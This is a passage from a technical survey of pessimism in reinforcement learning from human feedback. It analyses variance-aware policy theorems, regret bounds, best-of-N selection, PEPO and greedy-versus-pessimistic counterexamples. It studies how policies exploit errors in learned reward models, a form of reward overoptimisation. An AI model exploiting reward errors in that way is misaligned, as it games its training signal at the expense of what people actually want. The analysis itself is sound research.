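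The lower probability comes entirely from $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives precise estimates more weight than noisy ones. If all the variances are equal, the two formulas agree. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that staying close to a trusted policy makes a policy safer.

### Probabilities must add up to one

The solutions for $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ leave out the constraint that probabilities must add up to one. They add a multiple of $\hat r$ to the reference policy, which raises the probability of every response with a positive learned reward and generally changes the total.

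Suppose there are two responses, both with a true reward of 1, and the variances of their estimates are 1 and 100. Every policy has a return of exactly 1, so no policy can be worse than the reference. Yet the formulas give

$$P_1 = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{2}{\sqrt{101}}\right) \approx 42\%, \qquad P_2 = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{1.01}\right) \approx 16\%.$$

Every policy is tied here, and the theorem counts a tie as a failure, so by its own definition both probabilities should be 100%. The formulas also depend on where the reward scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 9 to both true rewards leaves every policy tied but lowers $P_1$ to 2.3% and $P_2$ to almost zero.

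The repair is to allow only changes that add up to zero. The vanilla policy then moves in the direction $\hat r - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the plain average of the learned rewards. The variance-aware policy moves in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\hat r - m)$, where $m$ is an average that weights each learned reward by the inverse of its variance. Let $c$ be the true rewards minus their plain average, and let $u$ be the true rewards minus their weighted average. The corrected probabilities are

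$$P_1 = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|c\|^2}{\sqrt{c^\top\Sigma\, c}}\right), \qquad P_2 = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}\right).$$

The entries of $c$ sum to zero, and $c$ and $u$ differ only by a constant, so $\|c\|^2 = c^\top u$. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives $\|c\|^2 \le \sqrt{c^\top\Sigma c}\,\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}$, and $P_2 \le P_1$ follows as before whenever the true rewards are not all equal. Banerjee and Gopalan, now with Saha, make the same repair in a later revision. They require the changes to sum to zero for each prompt, allow correlated errors, and keep the policy very close to the reference.

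For example, let the true rewards be $-1$, $0$ and $1$, with variances 9, 1 and 1. The plain average is 0, so the vanilla formula gives $\Phi(-2/\sqrt{10})$, or about 26%. The weighted average is $8/19$ and $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u$ is about 0.737, so the variance-aware formula gives $\Phi(-0.858)$, or about 20%.

This version passes the replacement test. If the learned rewards stay centred on $(-1, 0, 1)$ but we judge the policies by a different reward, $g = (-1, 1, 0)$, the vanilla policy falls short 38% of the time and the variance-aware one 62% of the time, so the conclusion is false for $g$. The theorem does contain information about the true reward, which comes from the premise that the errors average zero around it.

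With only two responses, the repaired theorem shows no advantage for either method. A policy can differ from the baseline only by moving probability from one response to the other. Both policies therefore move it to the response with the higher estimate, and both fall below the baseline exactly when the estimates are in the wrong order.

### How large the advantage can be

The same argument proves a stronger result than the published theorem. A developer could multiply the learned rewards by any fixed positive weights before deciding which way to move, with the changes still adding up to zero. Whatever the true rewards are, no weights give a lower failure probability than the inverse variances.

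The method can also backfire. If the real variances are all equal, the vanilla policy already has the best weights, so reweighting by inaccurate variance estimates can only match it or do worse. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%, so such estimates are often inaccurate. The revision by Banerjee and Gopalan includes a test in which reweighting by variances estimated from three models does harm.

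Even with exact variances, the advantage has a ceiling. Call a policy's average gain divided by the gain's standard deviation its signal-to-noise ratio, leaving out the multipliers $a$ and $b$. If all the variances lie between $v$ and $V$, the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result related to Cauchy–Schwarz, implies that reweighting can raise this ratio by a factor of at most

$$\frac{v+V}{2\sqrt{vV}}.$$

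In the ensemble of ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained, the score variances ranged from about 3 to 14, so the factor is at most 1.31. If the vanilla policy had a 30% chance of doing worse than the reference, the variance-aware policy's chance would be no lower than 25%.

### When a probability reaches zero

The repaired proof still assumes that no probability becomes negative. In a real policy, any probability that would become negative has to be set to zero, and this can make the conservative policy more likely than the maximiser to fall below the baseline.

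Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with variances 1, 1 and 0.01, and the reference policy chooses among them equally often, for a return of one third. Let the vanilla allowance be $\varepsilon = 2/3$, the smallest value that allows any policy, and set the variance-aware allowance by the theorem's rule. The vanilla policy always gives the response with the highest estimate, so it falls below the reference only when that is the third response, which happens about 10% of the time. The variance-aware policy makes adjustments too small to bring any response's probability to zero, and it falls below the reference about 24% of the time.

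Which policy is safer depends on whether the developer is more worried about how often a policy fails or how much it loses when it does. The vanilla policy loses a third of a point when it fails, while the variance-aware policy fails more than twice as often but never loses more than 0.06 points.

To be sure that no probability reaches zero, a policy must not move much further from the reference policy than the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and parts of words from which it builds text) has about $10^{150}$ possible responses of 32 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-150}$. Banerjee and Gopalan acknowledge in their revision that the order can reverse once probabilities reach zero, and that language models cannot meet the distance requirement.

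### How often, but not how badly

The theorem compares how likely two policies are to fall below the baseline, but it doesn't limit how far below they fall. As long as no probability reaches zero, doubling the distance a policy moves from the baseline doubles every gain and every loss but doesn't change the probability of failure.

The inequality also does not keep either probability low. In the repaired model, neither can exceed 50% when the true rewards differ, but both can come close. If the true rewards in the earlier example are $-0.1$, $0$ and $0.1$ instead of $-1$, $0$ and $1$, the vanilla policy falls below the baseline 47.5% of the time and the variance-aware policy 46.6% of the time. The learned reward is then almost pure noise, but both policies still move as far as their constraints allow.

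The comparison also holds only on average over possible errors. For a particular learned reward, the vanilla policy can do better than the reference while the variance-aware one does worse. This happens in the original example, with true rewards of $-1$, $0$ and $1$, if the learned rewards are $-3$, $2$ and $0$. The variance-aware policy gives little weight to the worst response's low estimate, which is noisy, and moves probability from the best response to the middle one.

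### The companion bound

Banerjee and colleagues motivate their method with another theorem. Let $n$ be the number of prompt–response pairs, let $d = \pi - \pi_0$ be the change in policy, and let $\|d\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{d^\top\Sigma d}$. For any $\beta > 0$, the theorem as printed says that

$$\max_d\,\big(\hat r^\top d - \beta\|d\|_\Sigma\big) \;\le\; \max_d\, r^{*\top}d$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-n/\beta^2}$, where each entry of $d$ can be anything from $-2$ to $2$.

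The left side of this inequality is the highest penalised estimate of the gain, and the right side is the largest true gain that any change could achieve. The true gain of the change that the method selects is on neither side, and it could be negative even if the inequality holds. The theorem as stated therefore gives no guarantee for the policy a developer would deploy.

The exponent is also inverted. A larger $\beta$ means a larger penalty, which should make the inequality more likely to hold, but the printed probability falls as $\beta$ rises. Suppose $n = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 10$ and every true reward is zero. The right side is then zero, and the left side is positive whenever the errors, each divided by its standard deviation, form a vector longer than 10. That vector's typical length is about 32, so the inequality almost always fails, although the printed formula gives it a 99.995% probability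 of holding.

The proof uses $\beta = \sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)}$, which corresponds to a probability of $1 - e^{-\beta^2/n}$. For 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this gives $\beta \approx 54.7$, although the earlier chi-squared calculation shows that 32.8 is enough.

The proof also contains a better result than the one it is supposed to establish. With high probability, it bounds the error in the estimated gain of every possible change at once. Let $\hat d$ be the change with the highest penalised gain. Making no change has a penalised gain of zero, so

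$$r^{*\top}\hat d \;\ge\; \hat r^\top\hat d - \beta\|\hat d\|_\Sigma \;\ge\; 0.$$

This is safe policy improvement with no margin, and the argument still works when the choice is restricted to genuine policies. The penalty has the same form as the distance penalty derived earlier for the worst-case gain over a baseline, but gives more weight to responses with noisy rewards.

The policy that satisfies this guarantee keeps the reference policy when the evidence is weak, unlike the one in the comparative theorem. In the example with true rewards of $-1$, $0$ and $1$, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta \approx 2.45$. The penalised rule then departs from the reference for only about 11% of possible learned rewards, and it does worse than the reference for at most 5%. The variance-aware policy from the comparative theorem always departs from the reference, and it does worse 20% of the time.

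### What the experiments measured

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation of three responses in which the worst response also has the noisiest estimate. The vanilla policy has a 39% chance of doing worse than a uniform reference policy, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware one.

Their experiments with language models use a different objective from the theorem's. The variance-aware version maximises the average of

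$$\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

while the vanilla version leaves out the variance $\sigma^2$. Without the variance, the average of the logarithm is the ordinary KL penalty, which is never negative and is zero at the reference policy. Multiplying by the variance changes this. Suppose two responses have equal learned rewards, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the variances are 1 and 100. The objective is highest when the policy gives the more certain response 81% of the time, and the "penalty" there is about $-18$. The objective therefore rewards moving away from the reference policy, as long as the policy abandons uncertain responses. In the revision by Banerjee and Gopalan, this rule sometimes does worse than the plain one.

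The 2024 results suggested that caution greatly reduced the gain in reward. Banerjee and Gopalan reported an average reward of 0.19 for the reference policy, 0.22 for the variance-aware policies and 0.34 for the vanilla ones, so the variance-aware policies achieved only a fifth of the vanilla policies' improvement over the reference.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 variance-aware policies and 80 vanilla ones for each combination of language model and scoring method, and counted how many did worse than the reference. In the 2025 version, the average rewards of the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they were 0.34 for variance-aware and 0.31 for vanilla.

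| Model trained | Source of the scores | Variance-aware policies below reference | Vanilla policies below reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten reward models | 5% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 24% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 39% |
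| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 29% |

The variance-aware method has the lower failure rate in every row. Four of the seven differences are far too large to be due to chance. The paper reports that the three smallest are also statistically significant, with p-values of 0.03 to 0.04, but with 80 policies per method the standard test gives p-values of about 0.2.

In another result that fits the theory well, the benefit shrank when Gemini 2.0 Flash scored responses on a narrower scale, which made the variances more alike. The variance of average rewards was 4.5 times as high among vanilla policies as among variance-aware ones on a scale of 1 to 100, but 1.8 times as high on a scale of 1 to 10.

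The GPT-2 comparison is the most informative because a separate, larger reward model judged the results. But all 80 runs of each method used the same ensemble and scored each response by the average of its ten models, so the errors in the learned reward were the same in every run. The runs differed only through chance in training and in the sampling of responses. The theorem's probability is over errors in the learned reward, so the 5% and 29% are not estimates of $P_2$ and $P_1$. The drop from 29% to 5% is also too large for the theorem's mechanism to explain. It corresponds to a threefold rise in the signal-to-noise ratio, which would require variances that differ by a factor of more than 30, but those measured in the ensemble differed by a factor of about 5.

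The other six comparisons made the theorem's most important premise true by construction. Training drew random scores for each text from the language model's range for that text, and the midpoint of the range counted as the true reward. The errors therefore averaged zero, and the method had their exact variance. Real reward models can share errors that averaging their scores doesn't remove.

The scoring system also drew a new random score each time it evaluated a response. In the theorem, an error that makes a bad response look good stays in the learned reward throughout training, and the vanilla policy exploits it. In these six experiments, such an error disappeared at the next draw, so a vanilla policy trained for long enough would have been maximising the true reward.

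## Regret bounds against the unknown true reward

A policy can be better than the baseline and still be far worse than the best available policy, $\pi^*$. The regret of a chosen policy $\hat\pi$ against a comparison policy $\pi_c$ is $J^*(\pi_c) - J^*(\hat\pi)$. Regret is never negative against $\pi^*$, but it can be negative against any other policy, which means that the chosen policy is the better of the two. If the comparison policy is the baseline, a high-probability bound of $\zeta$ on regret is equivalent to safe policy improvement with margin $\zeta$. Most regret theorems compare the chosen policy with $\pi^*$, even though $\pi^*$ is unknown.

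### The lower-limit inequality

Suppose a developer has an estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ of each policy's return, with a margin $w(\pi)$, and chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest lower limit. If all the intervals are valid, then for any comparison policy

$$J^*(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - w(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_c) - w(\pi_c) \;\ge\; J^*(\pi_c) - 2w(\pi_c).$$

The chosen policy's true return is at least its lower limit, which is at least the lower limit of the comparison policy $\pi_c$. The lower limit of $\pi_c$ is at most twice its margin $w(\pi_c)$ below its true return. Regret against $\pi_c$ is therefore at most $2w(\pi_c)$, which does not depend on the chosen policy's margin.

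To bound regret against the best policy, add the gap between the best policy and the comparison policy, and use whichever comparison gives the lowest total:

$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\,\big[\,J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi) + 2w(\pi)\,\big].$$

In the running example, let the true returns of A, B and C be 0.50, 0.58 and 0.90, which all lie inside their intervals.

| Comparison policy | Gap to the best policy | Twice the margin | Total |
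|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The bound is 0.42. Pessimism chooses B, so the actual regret is $0.90 - 0.58 = 0.32$.

Choosing a policy from the data affects only the lower limits in this proof. The upper limit needs no correction for that choice because the comparison policy does not depend on the data. In the example, all three lower limits and the one upper limit hold together at least 90% of the time.

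The developer cannot calculate the 0.42 because it depends on the true returns. The intervals alone show that B's regret is at most C's upper limit minus B's lower limit, or $1.00 - 0.55 = 0.45$, and that C's regret is at most $0.65 - 0.40 = 0.25$. A developer who wanted the smallest worst-case regret over these intervals would therefore choose C, the plug-in maximiser. Pessimism instead maximises the worst-case return, and the inequality only limits how much regret this can cause.

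### Decisions with many steps

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the inequality to tasks with $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The algorithm uses data from $K$ recorded runs and works backwards from the last step. In each situation, it scores every action by estimating the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, then subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. It chooses the action with the highest score.

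Let $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ be the score of action $a$ in situation $s$ at step $h$. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which that score is too low, taking the algorithm's values for the next step as given. The regret against the best policy then splits exactly into three parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

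With a single decision, spurious correlation is the amount by which the chosen option's score exceeds its true value. Intrinsic uncertainty is the amount by which the best option's score falls short of its true value. Optimisation error is the best option's score minus the chosen option's score, and it cannot be positive if the policy picks the highest score. In the running example:

| Rule | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimisation error | Regret |
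|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the estimate (C) | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise the lower limit (B) | −0.03 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.32 |

Spurious correlation is another name for the winner's curse. If the penalty is at least as large as the error for every action in every situation, no score is too high, so this part of the regret cannot be positive. But the penalty also lowers the best policy's score, so the intrinsic uncertainty part can be as large as two margins instead of one, which explains the factor of 2 in the inequality.

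As with the winner's curse, removing the overstatement does not always reduce regret. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, every action is worth zero, so every policy has zero regret, and the other two parts of the regret exactly cancel the spurious correlation.

The resulting theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

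where $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty. This is the lower-limit inequality with the margins added up along the path that the best policy would take, and the same proof works for any other comparison policy. It rests on two premises. The penalties must cover all the errors at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the recorded rewards and transitions must come from the real task. Whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way at all.

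### Why data on one good policy are enough

The expectation in the bound is over what the best policy would do, so it doesn't matter how rarely the data contain other actions. In the simplest case, where each action's outcome is certain, the penalty at each step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the data contain the best policy's action at that step. The bound holds even though the algorithm cannot determine which policy is best.

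Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses. People have rated one of them 10,000 times and the other 999 once each, always with a 0 or a 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, all 1,000 intervals contain the true mean ratings with 95% probability if the margin is 0.023 for the first response and 2.3 for each of the others. When they do, and the response with 10,000 ratings is the best, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most 0.046.

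A plug-in maximiser would very probably choose one of the others, because a single rating of 1 is a perfect score. The same steps bound the maximiser's regret by $w(\pi_c) + w(\hat\pi)$, which includes the margin of the policy it chose. Here that bound is more than 2, although regret cannot exceed 1.

If the best response is one of the 999, the bound against it is 4.6, which guarantees nothing. The pessimistic policy is still within 0.046 of the well-rated response, but if that response is worth 0.10 and the best is worth 0.95, a regret of 0.85 is consistent with the theorem. The theorem gives a useful bound only against policies that the data cover, so if none of them is good, it does not guarantee a good policy.

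No algorithm can avoid this dependence entirely. Jin and colleagues study linear tasks, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. They prove that for every algorithm there is a linear task and a way of collecting data in which its regret is, on average, at least a constant multiple of the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Their upper bound is larger by a factor that grows with $d$ and $H$, so the method is minimax optimal up to that factor. Because the lower bound concerns the worst case for every algorithm, it leaves open whether a greedy one could do equally well.

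The upper bound can be very loose. When the data cover the best policy well, it is proportional to $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A ten-step task with ten situations and four actions has $H = 10$ and $d = 40$. If every action has a deterministic outcome and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the 95% bound on regret is about 39 with a million recorded runs ($K = 1{,}000{,}000$), even if all of them followed the best policy. No policy can earn more than 10 in this task. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about two billion runs.

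### Margins for a language model

A language model answering a prompt chooses one of many responses, so the simple version of the inequality applies. The hard part is finding a valid margin for every policy.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* derives one from the learned reward's average accuracy. Let $\gamma$ be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, after removing each prompt's average error, which cancels when two policies are compared. Let $C(\pi)$ be coverage as defined earlier, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's estimated gain over the reference policy is at most

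$$w(\pi) = \gamma\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}.$$

The pessimistic policy's regret against the best policy is therefore at most $2\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1}$. The greedy bound has the same form, but it uses the coverage of the least-covered response that any candidate reward function ranks first. If the reference policy gives the best response 10% of the time and $\gamma$ is 0.05, the pessimistic bound is 0.30. If some candidate reward function's top response to every prompt has a reference probability of one in a million, the greedy bound is 100.

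The pairwise method fits differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If a finite list of candidate reward functions includes one with the right differences, $\gamma$ falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of prompts, up to constants. More responses per prompt reduce only part of the error. The pointwise method fits the rewards themselves, and its bound has an additional error term that more data cannot remove if the candidates cannot represent shifts shared by all responses to a prompt. To apply the pessimistic rule, the developer also has to know $\gamma$ and the reference policy's probabilities.

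When responses are long, the bound's usefulness depends heavily on the comparison policy. Suppose the best response has 32 tokens and the reference policy gives each of them a probability of one half. Then $C(\pi^*) = 2^{32}$ and the margin is about $65{,}536\,\gamma$, so a bound against a policy that always gives this response is useless. A better comparison is a policy that draws from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses. Its coverage is 10 regardless of response length, and the argument still applies if the pessimistic rule searches over stochastic policies. The resulting guarantee is meaningful, but only against responses that the reference policy already gives fairly often.

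### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws $N$ drafts from the reference policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) construct a case where its regret is at least proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error.

Rare mistakes explain the growth. Suppose a reward model overrates one bad response by 0.5 and is otherwise perfect. If the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time, the root-mean-square error is only 0.05. But the response has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 300 drafts, and best-of-N may then choose it. With more drafts, even rarer responses are likely to appear, and the model can overrate those by more with the same root-mean-square error.

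Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unusual drafts. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract a multiple of the network's error from each draft's score. Their theorem compares the selected draft with the best of the $N$ drafts by true reward, so good responses that the model never drafted don't count. The regret of ordinary best-of-N grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$, but with the penalty it stays below a constant that doesn't depend on $N$.

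The setting is very simple, and Yu and colleagues say it is not meant to be realistic. A response is a list of normally distributed features. The true reward is a weighted sum of the relevant features. The learned reward has the right weights for these but also depends on irrelevant features. The penalty approximately measures how large the irrelevant features are.

In this setting, ordinary best-of-N never gets worse as $N$ grows. If the irrelevant part of the learned reward varies as much as the true reward, best-of-N achieves 71% of the improvement of perfect selection for every $N$. Its regret grows only because perfect selection improves faster, so the theorem doesn't reproduce the decline in quality that motivates the method. The proof also needs the relevant and irrelevant features to be independent, which the stated assumptions don't ensure. If better responses tended to be more unusual,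 the bound for the pessimistic version would grow with $N$ too.

The experiments show the decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy of ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 drafts, while the pessimistic version peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On the harder BigBench-Hard tasks, ordinary best-of-N ended at 1.7% and the pessimistic version at 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical draft did better than either, at 22.1%, so the pessimistic version's improvement over ordinary best-of-N on those tasks owed little to a sensible margin around a useful reward estimate.

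Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse soft best-of-N, which selects a draft at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat r}$. At $\beta = 0$ it is the reference policy, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. The comparison policy is the one with the highest true reward. Let $C^*$ be one divided by the reference policy's total probability of giving a response with the highest true reward, and let $\hat C$ be the same for the highest learned reward. If both rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the learned reward reaches $R$, the regret for a prompt is at most

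$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\,\Big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}\Big) \;+\; 2R\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\tfrac{\hat C-1}{N}\Big)} \;+\; \frac{\log C^*}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_\beta$ is an average squared error. As $\beta$ rises, it gives more weight to large errors and approaches the largest squared error on any response. More drafts reduce only the middle term, roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bound requires coverage of both the responses that the learned reward ranks highest and those that are truly best, so covering one good policy is not enough.

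For example, let $R = 1$, $C^* = 10$, $\hat C = 100$, $\beta = 10$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta} = 0.02$. With 1,000 drafts the bound is 0.93, which is barely informative on a scale from 0 to 1.

For ordinary best-of-N, the last term disappears and $\varepsilon_\beta$ becomes the largest squared error, which is why the bound can avoid growing with $N$ without contradicting Huang and colleagues' result. In the example of the overrated response, the largest error is 0.5, ten times the root-mean-square error. Aminian and colleagues show that soft best-of-N can have the smaller bound when the largest error is much bigger than the average, but comparing two upper bounds does not establish which method has less regret.

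### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* introduces PEPO, a pessimistic version of DPO. PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ groups, trains a policy on each, and bases each response's probability on the lowest that any of the $L$ policies assigns to it, so a response needs support from all of them.

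The theorem allows any comparison policy $\pi_c$, but it measures performance by true reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. It assumes finitely many prompts and responses, comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and true rewards between 0 and $R$. With $N$ comparisons, $|X|$ prompts and $|A|$ responses, regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)\,e^{R}\,|X|\,|A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

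apart from logarithmic factors and powers of $R$. Coverage here is relative to the policy that produced the data, which the developer doesn't need to know. A second bound falls as $1/(\beta N)$, but it depends on the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probabilities and the data's, instead of the average ratio. For regret in true reward alone, the developer must add up to $\beta$ times the comparison policy's own KL divergence.

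The factor $|X||A|^2$ makes the bound uninformative for real language models and is large even for small problems. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses, a coverage of 10 and $R = 5$, achieving a bound of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 44 billion comparisons, before counting the omitted factors. The theorem would also require 51 policies, but in the experiments two or three were enough to prevent the decline in quality that ordinary DPO showed with longer training. Those results are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain why so few policies were enough.

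Developers can also reduce regret by collecting better data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret relative to the policy that maximises true reward with a KL penalty. The bound depends on a coverage factor and on the error that remains after the developer corrects an automatic judge with some true scores. The coverage factor involves a whole path of policies between the trained policy and the comparison policy. The paper also gives a method for choosing which responses to score to keep a bound on regret small.

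### Severe harm in an average

Regret is a difference between averages, so small gains on many prompts can outweigh a severe loss on a few. Suppose a new policy scores 0.02 higher than the comparison policy on 99% of prompts and 0.90 lower on the other 1%. Its regret is about −0.011, so it counts as the better policy.

The bound of Jin and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it holds for every starting situation, not just on average. It still averages over everything that happens afterwards, and it is largest for unusual starting situations, where the data contain few examples of what the best policy would do.

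Regret also depends on the scale of the reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a response that leads to someone's death lowers the reward by at most 1. If one conversation in 100,000 ends this way, the regret rises by at most 0.00001. The theorems assume a limited range of rewards. If a developer widened that range by scoring such outcomes at −10,000, bounds proportional to the range would become about 10,000 times larger, and the bound for PEPO, which grows exponentially with the range, would be too large to be useful.

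## Whether pessimism provably beats maximising an estimate

A regret bound for a pessimistic policy gives no information about the plug-in maximiser's regret. Even upper bounds for both policies are not enough to compare them. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, for example, the greedy policy can have a much larger bound than the pessimistic one and still have no regret. To prove that pessimism is better, a theorem also needs a lower bound on the maximiser's regret for the same problems.

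### A problem on which maximising fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that when rewards are learned from comparisons, a greedy policy can do badly where a pessimistic one does well. They assume that each option has known features, that its true reward is a weighted sum of them, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The greedy policy uses the weights fitted by maximum likelihood, and the pessimistic policy uses a confidence set around those weights.

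The theorem concerns a problem with four options. The true weights are $-1$ and $0.1$, ignoring a third that affects no option. For every number of comparisons $n > 1$, the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt{n}$.

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
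|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the comparisons are between options 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between options 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first weight. Option 3 is better, but option 2 wins that comparison with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 27%. When option 2 wins, the fitted first weight is almost always positive, which makes option 1 look better than option 4 and option 2 look better than option 3. The greedy policy then picks option 1 or 2 and has a regret of at least 1.

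More comparisons of options 1 and 2 cannot correct the mistake, so the expected regret approaches 0.27 as $n$ grows. The published proof covers only $n$ above 500, but a direct calculation gives at least 0.26 for every $n > 1$.

The failure persists however large $n$ becomes, because the data include only one comparison with option 3. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons were between options 2 and 3, option 2 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning at least half of those 100. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness when the data contain rewards instead of comparisons. Picking the option with the highest average reward can leave a regret that never shrinks, even if almost all the data come from the best option.

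The pessimistic policy does well even though option 4 never appears in the data. Options 4 and 3 differ by the same feature as options 1 and 2, so the $n-1$ comparisons measure how much better option 4 is than option 3. If rewards are measured relative to option 3, option 3's lower limit is exactly zero. When the confidence set is valid, the lower limits for options 1 and 2 are no higher than $-0.9$ and $-1$. The policy therefore picks option 3 or 4, and its regret is at most 0.1 for any $n$. With enough data, it picks option 4.

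The general bound, for $d$ features, is

$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi^*-v)\big\|.$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the best policy's average features, $v$ is a reference point, and $\Sigma$ records which feature differences the comparisons measured. The last factor acts as a coverage factor and is small when the data measure the difference between the best policy and the reference well. The number $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the permitted range of rewards grows. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method has a better worst-case rate over problems whose coverage factor is below a fixed limit. On the four-option problem, $1/\gamma$ is about 19. If the unspecified constant $C$ is 1, the 95% bound falls below 0.1 only after about 216,000 comparisons.

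### The reference point can reverse the result

Comparisons do not determine the zero of the reward scale, so this kind of pessimism has to measure rewards relative to a reference point. The success above depends on using option 3 as that reference. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data, which here are those of option 2.

The data give a precise estimate of option 1's value relative to option 2, but the relative values of options 3 and 4 both depend on the single comparison. That comparison has a 27% chance of going the wrong way, so a confidence set that is valid 95% of the time must be wide enough to allow for this. With a set that wide and a large $n$, the pessimistic policy always picks option 1 or 2. Its regret is therefore at least 1, compared with an average of 0.27 for the greedy policy.

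This does not contradict the theorem, because the coverage factor now grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound never becomes small. The rule is the relative pessimism used in safe policy improvement, with the reference point as the baseline. If the confidence set is valid, the chosen policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as option 2, but option 2 is the worst of the four options.

### Why pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules tie

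Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their setting, a developer chooses among $k$ options, called arms, with $n_i$ noisy observations of arm $i$. The true means lie between 0 and 1. Each rule picks the arm with the highest index

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average observed reward. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule, which favours arms with little data. The family includes every $\alpha$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, where $\beta = \sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ is the multiplier that makes all $k$ confidence intervals valid at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

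Their first theorem is a lower bound for every possible method. If the arms are numbered from least to most observed, the worst-case regret for those counts is at least

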